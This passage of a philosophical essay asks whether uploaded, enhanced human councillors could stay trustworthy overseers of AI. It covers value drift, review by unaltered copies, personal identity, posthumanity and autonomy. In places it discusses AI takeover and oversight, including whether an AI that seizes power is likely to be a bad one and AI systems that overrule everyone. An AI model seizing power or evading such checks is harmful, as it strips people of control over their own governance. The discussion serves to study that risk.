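Carlsmith quotes the AI researcher Katja Grace, who replies that human faces are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But machine learning systems that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose. Their errors are small and spread over the whole picture, so the result usually looks like a person. Perhaps a mind that learned our values imperfectly would also get them roughly right throughout.

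This helps more with some kinds of drift than with others. A councillor who changes gradually over centuries might well end up like one of Grace's faces, slightly different everywhere but still recognisably decent. An emulation error could be much more like a missing nose. If the engineers fail to scan for one type of receptor, the copy lacks it throughout the brain, and people might need that receptor to feel sympathy.

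People may also come to agree if they think for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly, and Forethought doubts it too. If there are no moral facts, little would bring different people to the same view. If there are, they may be so strange that people who discover them would rather not act on them.

A better reply is that most people don't want to maximise anything. They want a good life and safety for their children, and beyond a certain point more resources make little difference to them. People with slightly different ideas of a good life can share a planet. Extremal Goodhart applies when somebody pushes a goal to its limit, so the values of a councillor who has no such goal could drift somewhat without causing a catastrophe. It is less clear whether she would stay that way. Forethought points out that very rich people run out of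 ordinary things to want, and then spend their money on whichever desires have no limit.

Carlsmith puts most weight on the balance of power. Humans didn't share one set of values before AI either, and we get by because nobody can impose their ideal universe on everyone else. On this view, Yudkowsky's story is frightening because someone, human or machine, becomes a dictator.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay goes further and questions whether more powerful beings with different values are bad for us at all. If they were, the commenter argues, ordinary population growth would be bad too, since every new person has somewhat different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet hardly anyone would expect to be better off if Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. The commenter grants that this argument could fail if the newcomers were warlike or formed a natural coalition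 against everyone else. Twelve uploads who live at the same speed and mostly have one another for company seem rather like such a coalition.

Sharing power also lets people with different values make deals. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a conflict between one side that wants to end the suffering of wild animals and another that wants to preserve nature. If they fight and each has an even chance of getting everything, each gets 50 points out of 100 on average. If they instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the nature lovers care about least, each side gets about 60 points for certain.

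Such deals work best between people who want different things. Forethought imagines two believers who both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods. Either could strike a better bargain with an environmentalist than with the other. Similarly, a councillor and her drifted copy would have very little to trade if they both wanted the whole universe for almost the same purpose. Forethought also worries that people could extract concessions by threatening to do something terrible, and that power could end up with so few people that nobody with the right values is left to bargain.

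So shared power makes drift much less dangerous, provided that the people sharing it don't all drift together.

### Catching drift and undoing it

The simplest safeguard is to alter the councillors in small steps and wait after each one. Small changes do less harm if they go wrong, and they give the brain time to adjust. But they are also harder to notice, and the process is slow. If the councillors ran at five times human speed, 100 alterations with a trial of one subjective year after each would take 20 years. By then, the council would be far behind the AI systems that the alterations were supposed to help it supervise.

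Unaltered copies could review the altered minds. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that a group of emulations could enhance a few members first and let the others study them before going further. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 22* discusses this approach. A councillor's unaltered copy would be an excellent judge in some ways, because she would know what the councillor used to think, which jokes she found cruel and when she was making excuses. She could also question the altered version for weeks of subjective time.

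The unaltered copy is less intelligent than the altered councillor she is judging. Suppose the councillor says an argument that takes two years to explain changed her mind about surveillance. The copy can't tell whether the councillor has become wiser or her values have drifted. If the copy rejects every argument she can't follow, the enhancement is useless, and if she accepts them all, she isn't really reviewing anything. A chain of copies, each only one step behind the next, would make every explanation easier to follow, but it would also bring back the problem of comparing each version only with the one before. The council would need both kinds of reviewer and a rule for settling disagreements between them.

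Reviewers do better with questions that don't require superior intelligence. They could ask the altered councillor to decide a few hundred ordinary cases that she decided before, such as whether to pardon a particular prisoner, and look for a pattern in the answers that changed. A councillor who remembers her old answers could repeat them, so the reviewers would need some cases that only they had seen.

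An uploaded mind whose values have changed could be restored from a saved copy, which doctors have never been able to do for a patient. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and restoring a copy from forty years ago also erases forty years of honest learning. Restoration doesn't help much if circumstances caused the change. If power corrupted the councillor, it will probably corrupt the restored copy too, unless her situation changes.

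Engineers could avoid nearly all drift by restarting the councillor from the same saved state every week. Salamon mentions saving a copy of yourself at a moment of peak productivity and going back to it whenever you start to feel differently, and says Big Brother could use the same method to keep your goals as he wants them. Whoever controls the backups decides which version of the councillor exists. That may be a greater danger than drift, because they could choose the version that serves their own interests.

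Testing and resetting an upload also raises a moral problem if the upload is a person who can suffer. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes two dangers in building digital minds. We could create minds that threaten us, or we could mistreat minds that deserve moral concern, and avoiding one danger can make the other worse. For example, putting a thousand copies of a councillor through a year of deliberate temptation would be an excellent test of her character, but the copies would live through a total of a thousand years of testing, and the engineers would presumably switch them off afterward.

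Enhancing many people together offers protection that none of these methods can give. Suppose each of the twelve councillors has a 10% chance of being corrupted, as in the example with one reviewer. The chance that at least one is corrupted is about 72%. But if the risks are independent, the chance that seven or more are corrupted, enough for a majority, is only about one in 20,000. If all twelve have the same alterations and the same faults, the chance of a corrupted majority is 10%.

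That is a good reason to have separate teams of engineers enhance the councillors in different ways. Doing so costs more and makes drift harder to recognise, because the reviewers can no longer assume that a difference between two councillors means something has gone wrong with one of them. Leaving some councillors unaltered would help. Over a longer period, however, the councillors who changed most might outcompete the rest.

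### An upload or a trained AI?

Uploading people might be worth the trouble if uploads were at least easier to trust than AI systems. Salamon argued for uploading people first on the grounds that they would be a "relatively known quantity". An AI has a much shorter track record than a politician, and its good behaviour may come from motives unlike any human's.

Familiar values aren't necessarily good ones, though. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, published in early 2025, Tom Davidson argues that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. Davidson says that people fall far short of their own standards, and that the AI models of the time were already kinder, more patient, more honest and less selfish than most people. But Davidson cautions that later systems could be less nice, because developers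 will increasingly train AI to do economically useful work on its own and devote a smaller share of the training to making it helpful, honest and harmless.

Comparing human and AI values by their averages may be misleading. A comment in the forum discussion of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* accepts that AI values could be better on average but notes that we are far less certain about them. Human values vary within a fairly narrow range, while an AI might care about something completely alien. This difference matters most if an AI seizes power, because that AI is probably one of the bad ones, and the worst AI could be much worse than the worst human. The councillors aren't a random sample of humans either. Voters chose them, which should help, but only from among people who wanted to run a country.

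Developers can study a trained AI far more easily than an uploaded mind. They control its training, can test it millions of times, and have put much more effort into reading the internal activity of language models than anyone has put into reading an emulated brain. They can also build a system with narrow abilities, whereas an uploaded person comes with everything evolution gave her, including ambition. An AI also doesn't need a perfect character to be useful. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith treats safety as a matter of controlling what an AI can do as well as what it wants. The same is true of an upload, although restricting a person's options is harder to justify.

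On her first day, an accurately uploaded councillor is probably a better choice than an AI for a position of trust, because everything people know about her still applies. Each alteration makes that knowledge less relevant. Salamon, who favours uploads on balance, warns that edited brains could "become inhuman fast". After a hundred alterations, the councillor would be a new kind of mind that had undergone very little testing, while AI developers would have had all that time to study their systems.

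A country might do best to use both emulated councillors and AI systems and have them check each other, since a brain and a trained network are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. This works only if the two are independent, and they wouldn't be if AI systems had built the emulations.

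## Would the enhanced mind still be human, and still be the same person?

Suppose one of the twelve councillors passes every test her reviewers can think of. Her values have hardly changed since engineers uploaded her, and she votes as she promised. A voter could still object that she isn't the woman who won the election, or that she is no longer human.

The complaint that an enhanced mind is no longer human is separate from the complaint that it is no longer the same person. In Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, Gregor Samsa wakes up as an insect but is still Gregor. If the councillor's identical twin secretly took over the seat, the voters would have a human councillor but not the person they elected. The plan has to answer both complaints, because the voters chose twelve particular people, and the reason for uploading them was to keep humans in charge.

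### What has to continue

Two things can be exactly alike without being the same thing. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines having a twin who is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate. If someone kills Chalmers, he doesn't survive just because his twin does. So a perfect likeness between the upload and the councillor doesn't prove that she survived. Survival requires some connection between them over time, and philosophers disagree about what that connection is.

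On biological theories, a person lasts only as long as a particular brain or living body, so the councillor died when the scan destroyed her brain. On psychological theories, she survives if someone later has memories, intentions and a character that come from hers in the right way, and an upload might meet that condition.

In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34% favoured a psychological theory of personal identity and 17% a biological one. The survey also asked about a teleporter that destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter, and 38% said the traveller survives while 31% said the traveller dies. When Chalmers and David Bourget ran the survey again in 2020, they asked directly about uploading, and roughly twice as many philosophers said it was death as said it was survival.

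Chalmers's main argument for survival starts with gradual uploading. Each month, engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain with a circuit that does the same job. If each replacement leaves him the same person, then the person after 100 months, who has no biological brain left, is still Dave. Anyone who denies this has to say either that Dave died in a particular month or that he died gradually. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, partly because ordinary brains also lose cells and replace their matter over the years. The process could also take hours, minutes or seconds, and at the limit engineers replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading.

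Weir (2024) replies in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that a person could probably survive having 1% of their brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not 100%. Unlike Lego, the circuits do a neuron's job, but that difference helps the argument only if doing the same job is enough to keep a person in existence, which is what it was supposed to prove. Chalmers also expects that friends and family would accept the result as Dave, but their acceptance wouldn't show that Dave had survived, because they would accept a good replica too.

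Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate to upload destructively. The councillors would probably undergo destructive uploading, since it is likely to be available first.

Olson argues in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* that a person can't move into a computer by a transfer of information, just as a shoe can't be sent by telegraph. In his view, people are material things, which can replace their parts over time but not all at once. If a person is an animal or a brain, that animal or brain stays behind after uploading, and whatever wakes up in the computer is new.

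Olson imagines two societies that own the same scan of the philosopher Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants a replica to interrogate about his work, because it thinks the man himself has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants the real Wittgenstein, to attract visitors. Neither society could do anything to get the result it wants instead of the other's. So if uploading moves a person into a computer, moving Wittgenstein and copying him are the same act.

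Some enthusiasts answer that a person is a pattern, which a brain and a computer can share. Olson objects that people change, for example by falling asleep, but patterns don't. Rearranging the chairs in a room gives them a new pattern without turning the old pattern into the new one. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) raise a similar objection to the idea that the mind is a program. A program is abstract, like an equation, and has no location or effects of its own, whereas a mind's thoughts make things happen.

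A defender of uploading can say that the councillor is a *running* program, which does have a location and effects. I think this answers Turner and Schneider, but it doesn't show that she moved. One process ran in her skull and another runs in the data centre, and the defender still has to explain what makes them a single person.

### Two claims to one seat

Now suppose an engineer accidentally starts the councillor's emulation in two data centres, one in the north and one in the south, and the copies live apart for a year before anyone notices. By then, the AI system that runs the electricity grid has started behaving oddly. Shutting it down needs seven votes, and of the other eleven councillors, six are in favour and five are against. The northern copy supports the shutdown and the southern copy opposes it. Both remember the election campaign and claim the seat.

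The northern and southern copies can't both be the woman who won the election. If they were, they would be one person, yet they disagree and live in different places. Nothing in their histories gives either copy a better claim to be her.

On a biological theory, neither copy is the councillor, and her seat has been empty since the scan. Many psychological theorists rule out branching by adding that a later person is you only if nobody else has an equally good claim. On that view, neither copy is the councillor either, although the northern copy would have been if the engineer had not made a mistake. Anyone who stole a councillor's scan could therefore remove her from office by running it. Olson points out that, under this condition, Martians who secretly copied your brain would end your existence mid-sentence without anyone noticing.

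Closest-continuer theories say that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. If engineers had altered only the northern copy, the southern one would presumably get the seat. A fresh copy made from the original scan might also have a better claim than the altered one, in which case whoever keeps the backups could unseat any enhanced councillor. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that in such cases there were two people all along, who shared a body until they separated. On that view, the voters unknowingly elected both, and the council has thirteen members.

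Derek Parfit concluded that identity isn't what matters. He thought we should care about the continuity of memory, character and intention. Both copies have this, and the northern copy has as much of it as an ordinary survivor, even though a second copy exists. This seems a sensible view for the councillor to hold before the scan, since it means the engineer's mistake is no disaster for her. It doesn't help the council, because both copies can continue her life but only one can cast her vote. The country needs a legal rule, such as giving the seat to the copy that officials registered first, so that the decision about the grid can be made without settling who each copy is. It would need another rule for how many votes copies get in elections.

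### Reasons to be scanned

Weir uses Parfit's work to argue that the usual case for uploading contradicts itself. Most people assume that a future person always either is them or isn't. Parfit argues instead that survival consists only of various continuities, and that in borderline cases the answer depends partly on how much continuity we decide to require, as it does when we ask whether England was still the same nation after 1066. If Parfit is right, survival matters much less than people suppose.

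Enthusiasts say we should want to upload to escape death, which makes sense only if survival matters as much as people ordinarily think. They also say uploading is possible because a person is just a pattern of memories and traits, a view like Parfit's.

The philosopher Ernest Sosa suggests that people who learn that survival is only continuity should value continuity. Similarly, someone who loves cubes and learns that they are six-sided solids with square faces should start to care about such solids, not stop caring about cubes. Weir thinks a better comparison is with someone who values amethyst for its magical power to prevent drunkenness, then learns that it is ordinary quartz and so loses that reason to value it. Which comparison is right depends on why people value survival. Most seem to value it without any theory of what it is, which favours Sosa's comparison.

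The dilemma is also less of a problem for the councillors than for people who upload for their own benefit. The country needs somebody who remembers its problems and will keep the councillor's promises, even if that person is not her. But if the country accepts this reasoning, it should admit that it may be asking twelve people to die and leave replacements. Weir adds that anyone who values continuity for its own sake should prefer enhancements that change as little as possible, but councillors who followed this advice would soon fall behind the AI systems.

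### If nobody is conscious

All this assumes that the upload has experiences. The philosopher John Searle doubts that running a program is enough to produce a mind. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to choose which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the ones that come in. His answers would convince a native speaker, but he doesn't understand any of them. Searle thinks all computers are in this position.

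Chalmers replies with the case in which engineers gradually replace Dave's neurons with circuits. If each circuit does exactly what its neuron did, Dave goes on behaving normally and saying that he is conscious. If he did lose consciousness, his experience would either vanish when engineers replaced one tiny part or fade while he sincerely reported that nothing had changed. Both seem unlikely, so Chalmers concludes that his experience probably remains. This is a good argument that perfect copies would be conscious, but it gives less support to the same claim about an emulation in which engineers have filled gaps with guesses. No test could settle the matter, because a councillor without experiences would pass any test that a conscious one would.

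The philosopher Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, treats the decision as a bet. Let p be the chance that uploads aren't conscious, L the value of the life you would have if you kept your brain, and U the value of life as a conscious upload. If an unconscious upload is worth nothing to you, you should upload only if

(1 − p) × U > L

If uploading has a 20% chance of killing the person, which Agar thinks is enough to make it irrational, the uploaded life has to be more than 1.25 times as good as the biological life they would otherwise have. Agar expects that biological life to be very good, because medicine may by then have made people's lives very long and healthy. But someone who thinks an uploaded life would be ten times as good should still upload.

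Much would stay the same for voters. Unconscious councillors would still set and achieve goals, so they could meet Chin and colleagues' definition of control. But they would fail the tracing condition, because they could not appreciate their own responsibility. The greater danger is that other people would make the same mistake. If citizens asked whether uploading was safe for everyone, the councillors would say that it had worked perfectly. If everyone took this advice, the country could be very well governed but have no conscious citizens left to benefit.

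### Species, abilities and values

It is hard to say whether the councillor is human, but for a different reason. Everyone we now call human belongs to one species, descends from other humans, has roughly human abilities and cares about roughly human things. Nobody has had to decide which of these makes a person human, because they have always gone together.

Many biologists define a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Agar used this definition in *Humanity's End* (2010) and expected that radically enhanced people would probably stop having children with everyone else. Blackford doubts this in *Destiny and Desire* (2021), arguing that people who never aged might mostly marry one another, as rich people in Hollywood do, without cutting themselves off from the human population. By this criterion, a person with edited genes and an unrecognisable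 mind could still be human, but a perfect upload would not be, even before any enhancement, because it would have no genes or living body. Neither result should matter much to voters worried about the council.

A criterion based on abilities seems more relevant. Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as thinking or staying healthy, far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. An upload running at 100 times human speed probably qualifies, but would stop qualifying if it were slowed to normal speed. The definition is harder to apply when a mind's abilities change without clearly increasing or decreasing. For example, Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, imagines descendants who share a rich kind of thought without language but lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence could express. A list of abilities that every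 human must have would be no better, since newborns lack most of the obvious candidates.

The last possibility is that anyone who shares human values counts as human. Agar thinks some experiences and ways of living are valuable for humans because of the kind of creature we are, and might mean nothing to another species. Blackford accepts that people nearly everywhere love their children and want their society to be safe, but finds few other values that all humans share. Many humans also value getting past human limits. A criterion this loose would exclude hardly anyone, and it would count an AI as human if it had learned to care about the same things.

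### Leaving the human network

Roden tries to define the posthuman by whether something still belongs to a particular system, without saying what all humans have in common.

Roden calls members of *Homo sapiens* narrow humans, and calls the whole network that has grown up around them the Wide Human. This network includes languages, laws, cities, farm animals and machines. It has also shaped the people who built it. Dairy farming, for instance, favoured adults who could digest milk. Anything that depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes to it is a wide human, including mobile phones and toothbrushes.

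A *wide descendant* of humans is anything that results from a technical process caused by part of the network or by an earlier wide descendant. This includes a child from an edited embryo, an upload, an AI, and, because the definition is recursive, anything that AI builds.

Roden defines a posthuman as a wide descendant that has left the network because of technical changes and can now keep itself going and reproduce without it. Its wide descendants are posthuman too. Roden calls this separation disconnection, and says it could happen gradually, as when one species splits from another. Posthumans don't have to be cleverer or better than humans, and a being far cleverer than any human would not be posthuman if it still needed people to repair it.

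An upload needs thousands of chips, which people make, power and repair. As long as the councillor depends on those people, she is a wide human, no matter how many times engineers alter her. Suppose robots controlled by the council then take over the chip factories, the mines and the power stations. She could then run and copy herself without anybody's help, so she would plausibly have become posthuman without any change to her mind.

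Roden's criterion is more useful to voters than the others in one respect, because people who supply the council's electricity have some power to withhold things from it, and they lose that power if it disconnects from them. But belonging to the network doesn't show that humans are in charge. AI systems also depend on people for chips and electricity, so they are wide humans too. If they overruled everybody but still relied on human electricians, the country's rulers would still count as wide humans.

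Roden also argues that nobody can know what posthumans would be like until some exist, so people who want to judge them have an interest in making or becoming posthumans. One objection is that we shouldn't take the risk without evidence that it will turn out well. Roden answers that a ban on everything with uncertain long-term effects would rule out almost any decision about technology. That may be so, but people usually learn from an experiment because they can stop it and try something else. They may be unable to stop disconnected beings, which by definition no longer need humans.

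### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to about the limit of what humans can now achieve, and rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) says that someone who loves a spouse and Jane Austen's novels has good reason not to become a posthuman or a chimpanzee, because those attachments depend on having a mind with roughly human abilities. Agar adds that neither posthumans nor chimpanzees are objectively inferior.

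Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, summarises the remaining objections to radical enhancement. A radically enhanced woman might find her earlier life so dull that she hardly bothered to remember it, which would cut her off from the person she used to be. Enhanced people might claim a higher moral status and treat everyone else as we treat laboratory animals. Unenhanced scientists would have to accept answers about the universe that they couldn't understand, and their work would lose much of its purpose.

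Blackford replies that people often make choices that will change their values, such as having children or joining the army, and that these choices can be reasonable because people's present values already include some openness to change. Blackford concedes that future parents can watch other parents first, whereas nobody has been through radical enhancement, and recommends moving slowly.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Agar's 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement* objects that computers already extend human intellect far beyond what was possible in the eighteenth century, and asks whether anyone living then could have justifiably condemned computers. The example shows that greater ability needn't ruin what people value. But a computer leaves its user's brain much as it was, and Agar worries mainly about changing the person.

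Brennan's own proposal is to reach radical enhancement through many moderate steps over generations. Each person would improve only moderately on their condition at about the age of two, and the gains of earlier generations would be built in before birth or in early childhood. People might eventually be far beyond us without anyone having lived through a radical change. This is a good answer for the species, but it can't help the councillors, who would go through every step themselves. Agar's reply to people in their position is that a gradual change can still be worth resisting, as dementia is.

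Agar allows exceptions. It makes sense to jump from a moving car if the car is heading for a cliff, and Agar would favour having posthuman children if that were the only way to avoid an apocalypse. Supporters of the council would say that AI has put the country in similar danger. If they are right, Agar's argument shows what the twelve would be giving up, but doesn't show that they should refuse.

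### Descendants who are nothing like us

Moravec expected machines to surpass biological humans, and he welcomed the prospect. His book *Mind Children* treats intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who will inherit what we have made and outgrow us. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book forecasting a society of uploads, has argued that values have always changed greatly over the generations. On this view, we should judge strange silicon descendants much as we would judge strange biological ones.

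In *The perils of post-persons*, Sparrow (2012) is astonished that Moravec and others can look forward so calmly to their own obsolescence. Hanson has a point, though, since few people today would want their great-great-grandparents to control their lives, and most parents hope their children will make up their own minds.

Moravec and Hanson give reasons to think the future could belong to our descendants, but that is different from our being in control of it. A woman whose daughter now runs the family business may be delighted with how things have turned out, but she no longer runs the business herself. If being descended from us were enough for human control, AI systems would qualify too, and there would be no need to upload anyone to preserve it.

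### The council at each stage

The table applies the four criteria to the council, with Roden's test of connection in its own column. The last row covers the AI systems for comparison.

| | Species | Descent | Human network | Abilities | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election day | Human | Ours | Inside | Human | Human |
| Faithful upload at normal speed | Not human | Ours | Inside | Human | Human |
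| Faster, with a larger working memory | Not human | Ours | Inside | Beyond human | Probably human |
| After a hundred alterations | Not human | Ours | Inside | Far beyond human | Uncertain |
| Able to run and copy itself without people | Not human | Ours | Outside | Far beyond human | Uncertain |
| The AI systems | Not human | Ours | Inside, for now | Beyond human in many ways | Uncertain |

The criteria first give different results at the scan, when the councillors stop being members of the human species but keep human abilities and values. Speeding them up takes their abilities beyond the human range, though their values may stay the same. By the hundredth alteration, nothing in the table clearly separates them from the AI systems they are supposed to supervise, except that their abilities may have grown more evenly.

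They do differ in their history, since each councillor began as a particular person whom people voted for. Whether that history still counts depends on the theory of identity. On a biological theory, all twelve councillors died before the first alteration. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of their mind, provided that each stage is continuous enough with the one before. On Parfit's view, a councillor keeps less of what matters in survival as the links with her old self weaken. After a hundred alterations, very little of it might be left, even though no single alteration did much damage.

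If the country's constitution allows only humans to hold office, someone has to define "human" before the first scan, because afterwards the councillors would be deciding whether they could keep their jobs.

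## When does a changed person's judgment still count as their own?

One of the twelve councillors promised in her campaign that no AI system would ever decide a criminal case. After forty alterations, she wants an AI system to replace the country's judges, a proposal that would have appalled her when she was elected.

Perhaps she spent years reading trial records and learned that human judges convict far more innocent people than the machine would. She made her promise to protect innocent people, and she still wants to protect them. Or perhaps she learned nothing new, but the engineers who improved her planning also made her care slightly less about strangers, and she now likes the machine because it is quick.

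An essay by tsvibt (2022), who writes about AI alignment, gives an example of learning that leaves an aim intact. You heat your house with whatever an alchemist's handbook lists as high in phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. After you learn about oxygen, you describe the fuel differently but still burn it to heat your house. A test that required a person's aims to stay the same would be enough if people learned only about means, but they also discover that they were wrong about what matters, and a good test should allow that.

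Philosophers discuss this problem as a question of autonomy, which means governing yourself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for autonomy into competence, such as being able to reason and control yourself, and authenticity, which means that your motives are really your own. Enhancement should make the councillor more competent, so the doubt is mainly about authenticity.

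### Asking her beforehand

The obvious safeguard is consent. Engineers explain each alteration, and the councillor agrees to it or refuses.

A rational chooser is supposed to imagine each outcome and pick the one they prefer. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in the 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that some choices don't fit this model. Suppose you could become a vampire, and your friends who have done it recommend it warmly. You can't know what it is like until you are one, and by then you will have a vampire's preferences. Having a first child is a more ordinary example.

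Patients often consent to operations they barely understand. But a patient with a bad hip wants to walk without pain, and will still judge the operation by that standard afterwards. An alteration to the councillor's mind, by contrast, may change the standard she uses to judge it.

Paul suggests that we can still choose such an experience rationally if we want to find out what it is like and who we would become. That seems a fair reason to have a child, but it is a poor reason for someone to change herself in this way if she holds office because of who she already is.

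### Asking her afterwards

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that freedom depends on which desires people want to act on. A reluctant drug addict wants the drug but also wants to resist the craving. Cyr (2018) explains in *Carving a Life from Legacy* that, on Frankfurt's account, people act freely if they act on a desire that they want to be moved by. The councillor meets this standard because she wants machine judges and, on reflection, is glad that she does.

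If engineers rewired a person's values thoroughly enough, that person would wholeheartedly approve of the new ones. *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* (De Marco, 2021) discusses two fathers invented by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Pat felt guilty about being a mediocre father and spent years turning himself into a good one. The other man was selfish and content to be so, until scientists erased his selfish values one night and implanted Pat's. In the morning he is surprised to care more about his daughter's education than about a new car. He decides that he has finally seen what matters and takes out a loan for her college fees. He approves of his new values as wholeheartedly as Pat does. Only Pat seems to have made his own decision, but nothing about the two men that day explains why.

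Asking the rewired father whether he approves of his approval doesn't help, because the scientists could have arranged that too. Likewise, even if every vampire is delighted, this mostly shows that they like what they have become. The councillors' satisfaction with their alterations would be weak evidence for the same reason. Regret would be much stronger evidence, since a change that corrupts someone's values will usually make them like the result.

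### Asking her at every step

Engineers could make each alteration small and ask for her approval before and after it. People already accept large changes that happen in small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out that love changes people little by little. Smiling at someone or having coffee with them doesn't transform you, but years later you may have a different life and different priorities.

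Small steps can also lead somewhere terrible. Suppose the councillor would at first accept one wrongful conviction in every 10,000. Each alteration makes her accept a rate 10% higher than before, and each version of her thinks this difference is too small to argue about. After 50 alterations, the rate has grown by a factor of

1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117

She now accepts more than one wrongful conviction in a hundred. She would have rejected that at once when she stood for election, but each version of her in between approved of the next.

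Comparing her with her starting point would catch this, but it would also flag moral progress. A man raised among slave owners might become an abolitionist in fifty steps just as small, and his younger self would have been horrified. A large change from the starting point is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that anything went wrong.

### Looking at how she got there

Their histories may distinguish Pat from the rewired father if approval can't. John Christman proposed a test that Mele (2020) quotes and examines in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A desire is your own if you didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if you had. The lack of resistance also can't be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. The selfish father fails this test because he would have objected if he had woken up and seen what the scientists were doing.

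The test is less useful for someone who has changed many times. If earlier alterations made the councillor more agreeable, she won't resist later ones, even though she can still reflect. Christman also acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that a theory based on self-reflection seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

Mele's own approach depends on what philosophers call bypassing. A change bypasses you if it gives you a new attitude without going through your abilities to assess, endorse and maintain your values. Bypassing doesn't always make people unfree. Indigestion can briefly alter someone's attention and so affect a decision, but hardly anyone would call the decision unfree. Mele therefore describes a much more extreme case. For years, your values ruled out even wanting to do a certain thing, and you were responsible for having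 those values. Then a recent bypassing that you didn't consent to and aren't responsible for suddenly and radically transformed them. Your new values now leave you unable to act otherwise, or able to do so only because of other implanted values. In that case, Mele says, you don't do the thing freely.

The councillor doesn't meet this condition, because she consented to every alteration and her values changed over forty steps instead of overnight. But that doesn't prove her new view is her own, since Mele offers the condition as sufficient for being unfree, not as necessary.

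Her consent may also cover less than it seems to. De Marco, writing about courts that might treat offenders' brains without their consent, argues that side effects can bypass a person just as intended effects do. For example, a drug that increases empathy might also give someone a taste for comedies. The councillor agreed to an alteration meant to improve her planning. If it also reduced her concern for strangers, she never agreed to that and had no chance to assess it.

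A test that rules out only manipulation by an agent would miss this kind of change. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* considers cases in which something that isn't an agent changes a person. If a badly modelled receptor changes the councillor in the same way the scientists changed the father, her new values aren't any more her own just because nobody intended them.

De Marco also asks how people might come to own values that someone else gave them. If manipulators implant in Judith a strong desire to punch her friend and change nothing else, she can judge this desire by the rest of her values, and will probably reject it. The rewired father is a harder case, because he judges his implanted values by those same values. De Marco reports that no defender of bypassing theories has fully solved this case.

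Mele suggests a partial solution. Suppose the father had always valued his own happiness most, and the scientists left that value alone. Over the following year, he finds that nothing makes him as happy as his children's welfare. His old value now gives him a reason to keep his new ones. The reason is not fully convincing, since his children make him happy partly because the scientists made him care about them. Still, judging his changed values by his unchanged ones is better than asking whether he is satisfied. This works only if enough of the old values remain, and deeper alterations leave fewer of them.

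### What she would want if she knew more

One could instead ask what the councillor would have wanted under better conditions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes asking this about humanity, as a first goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would act where those wishes agreed.

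In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count killing Steve as something Fred really wants.

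Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong. Spread means the answer is random or unpredictable. Muddle means the person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the answer to the person as they are now. If the councillor wants machine judges because of the trial records, the distance is short, since her earlier self would probably agree after seeing them, but it is very long if her reasons would mean nothing to her earlier self.

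Supporters of the council might say that enhancement turns this thought experiment into a real procedure. The altered councillor knows more and thinks faster, so she may be the wiser person the voters would have chosen if they could. But she is only one of the people her earlier self could have become.

Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of why reflection might not lead every mind to the same values. False beliefs eventually lead to failed predictions, but nothing similar corrects values that are consistent with each other, so reflection can settle on many different sets of values. Yudkowsky was describing AI systems, though the same may be true of people.

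The order in which someone meets ideas could strongly affect what they end up believing. Suppose the councillor reads a brilliant defence of individual rights in her first year, and an equally brilliant case for maximising everyone's welfare in her tenth. By then she is committed to rights and reads the second argument as an opponent. Had she read them in the opposite order, she might have ended up favouring welfare instead. Ten such influences can come in 3,628,800 orders, and picking the best one requires a view about what matters, which is what the procedure was meant to provide.

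Yudkowsky accepts that different starting methods for working out people's wishes might settle into different stable answers, or might converge. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random pattern in a simulation will die out. The hunter might come to share the scientist's interest after learning more, or that interest might just be the product of a different life.

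With uploads, engineers could at least measure spread by running 100 copies of the unaltered councillor and giving each the same evidence and arguments in a different order. If 95 came to favour machine judges, her change of mind probably didn't depend on the order in which she happened to read things. If they split evenly, it might have. Running the copies for one subjective year at five times human speed would cost about $7 billion by the earlier estimates, and they might reasonably object to being used. They also couldn't follow any argument that only an altered mind can understand.

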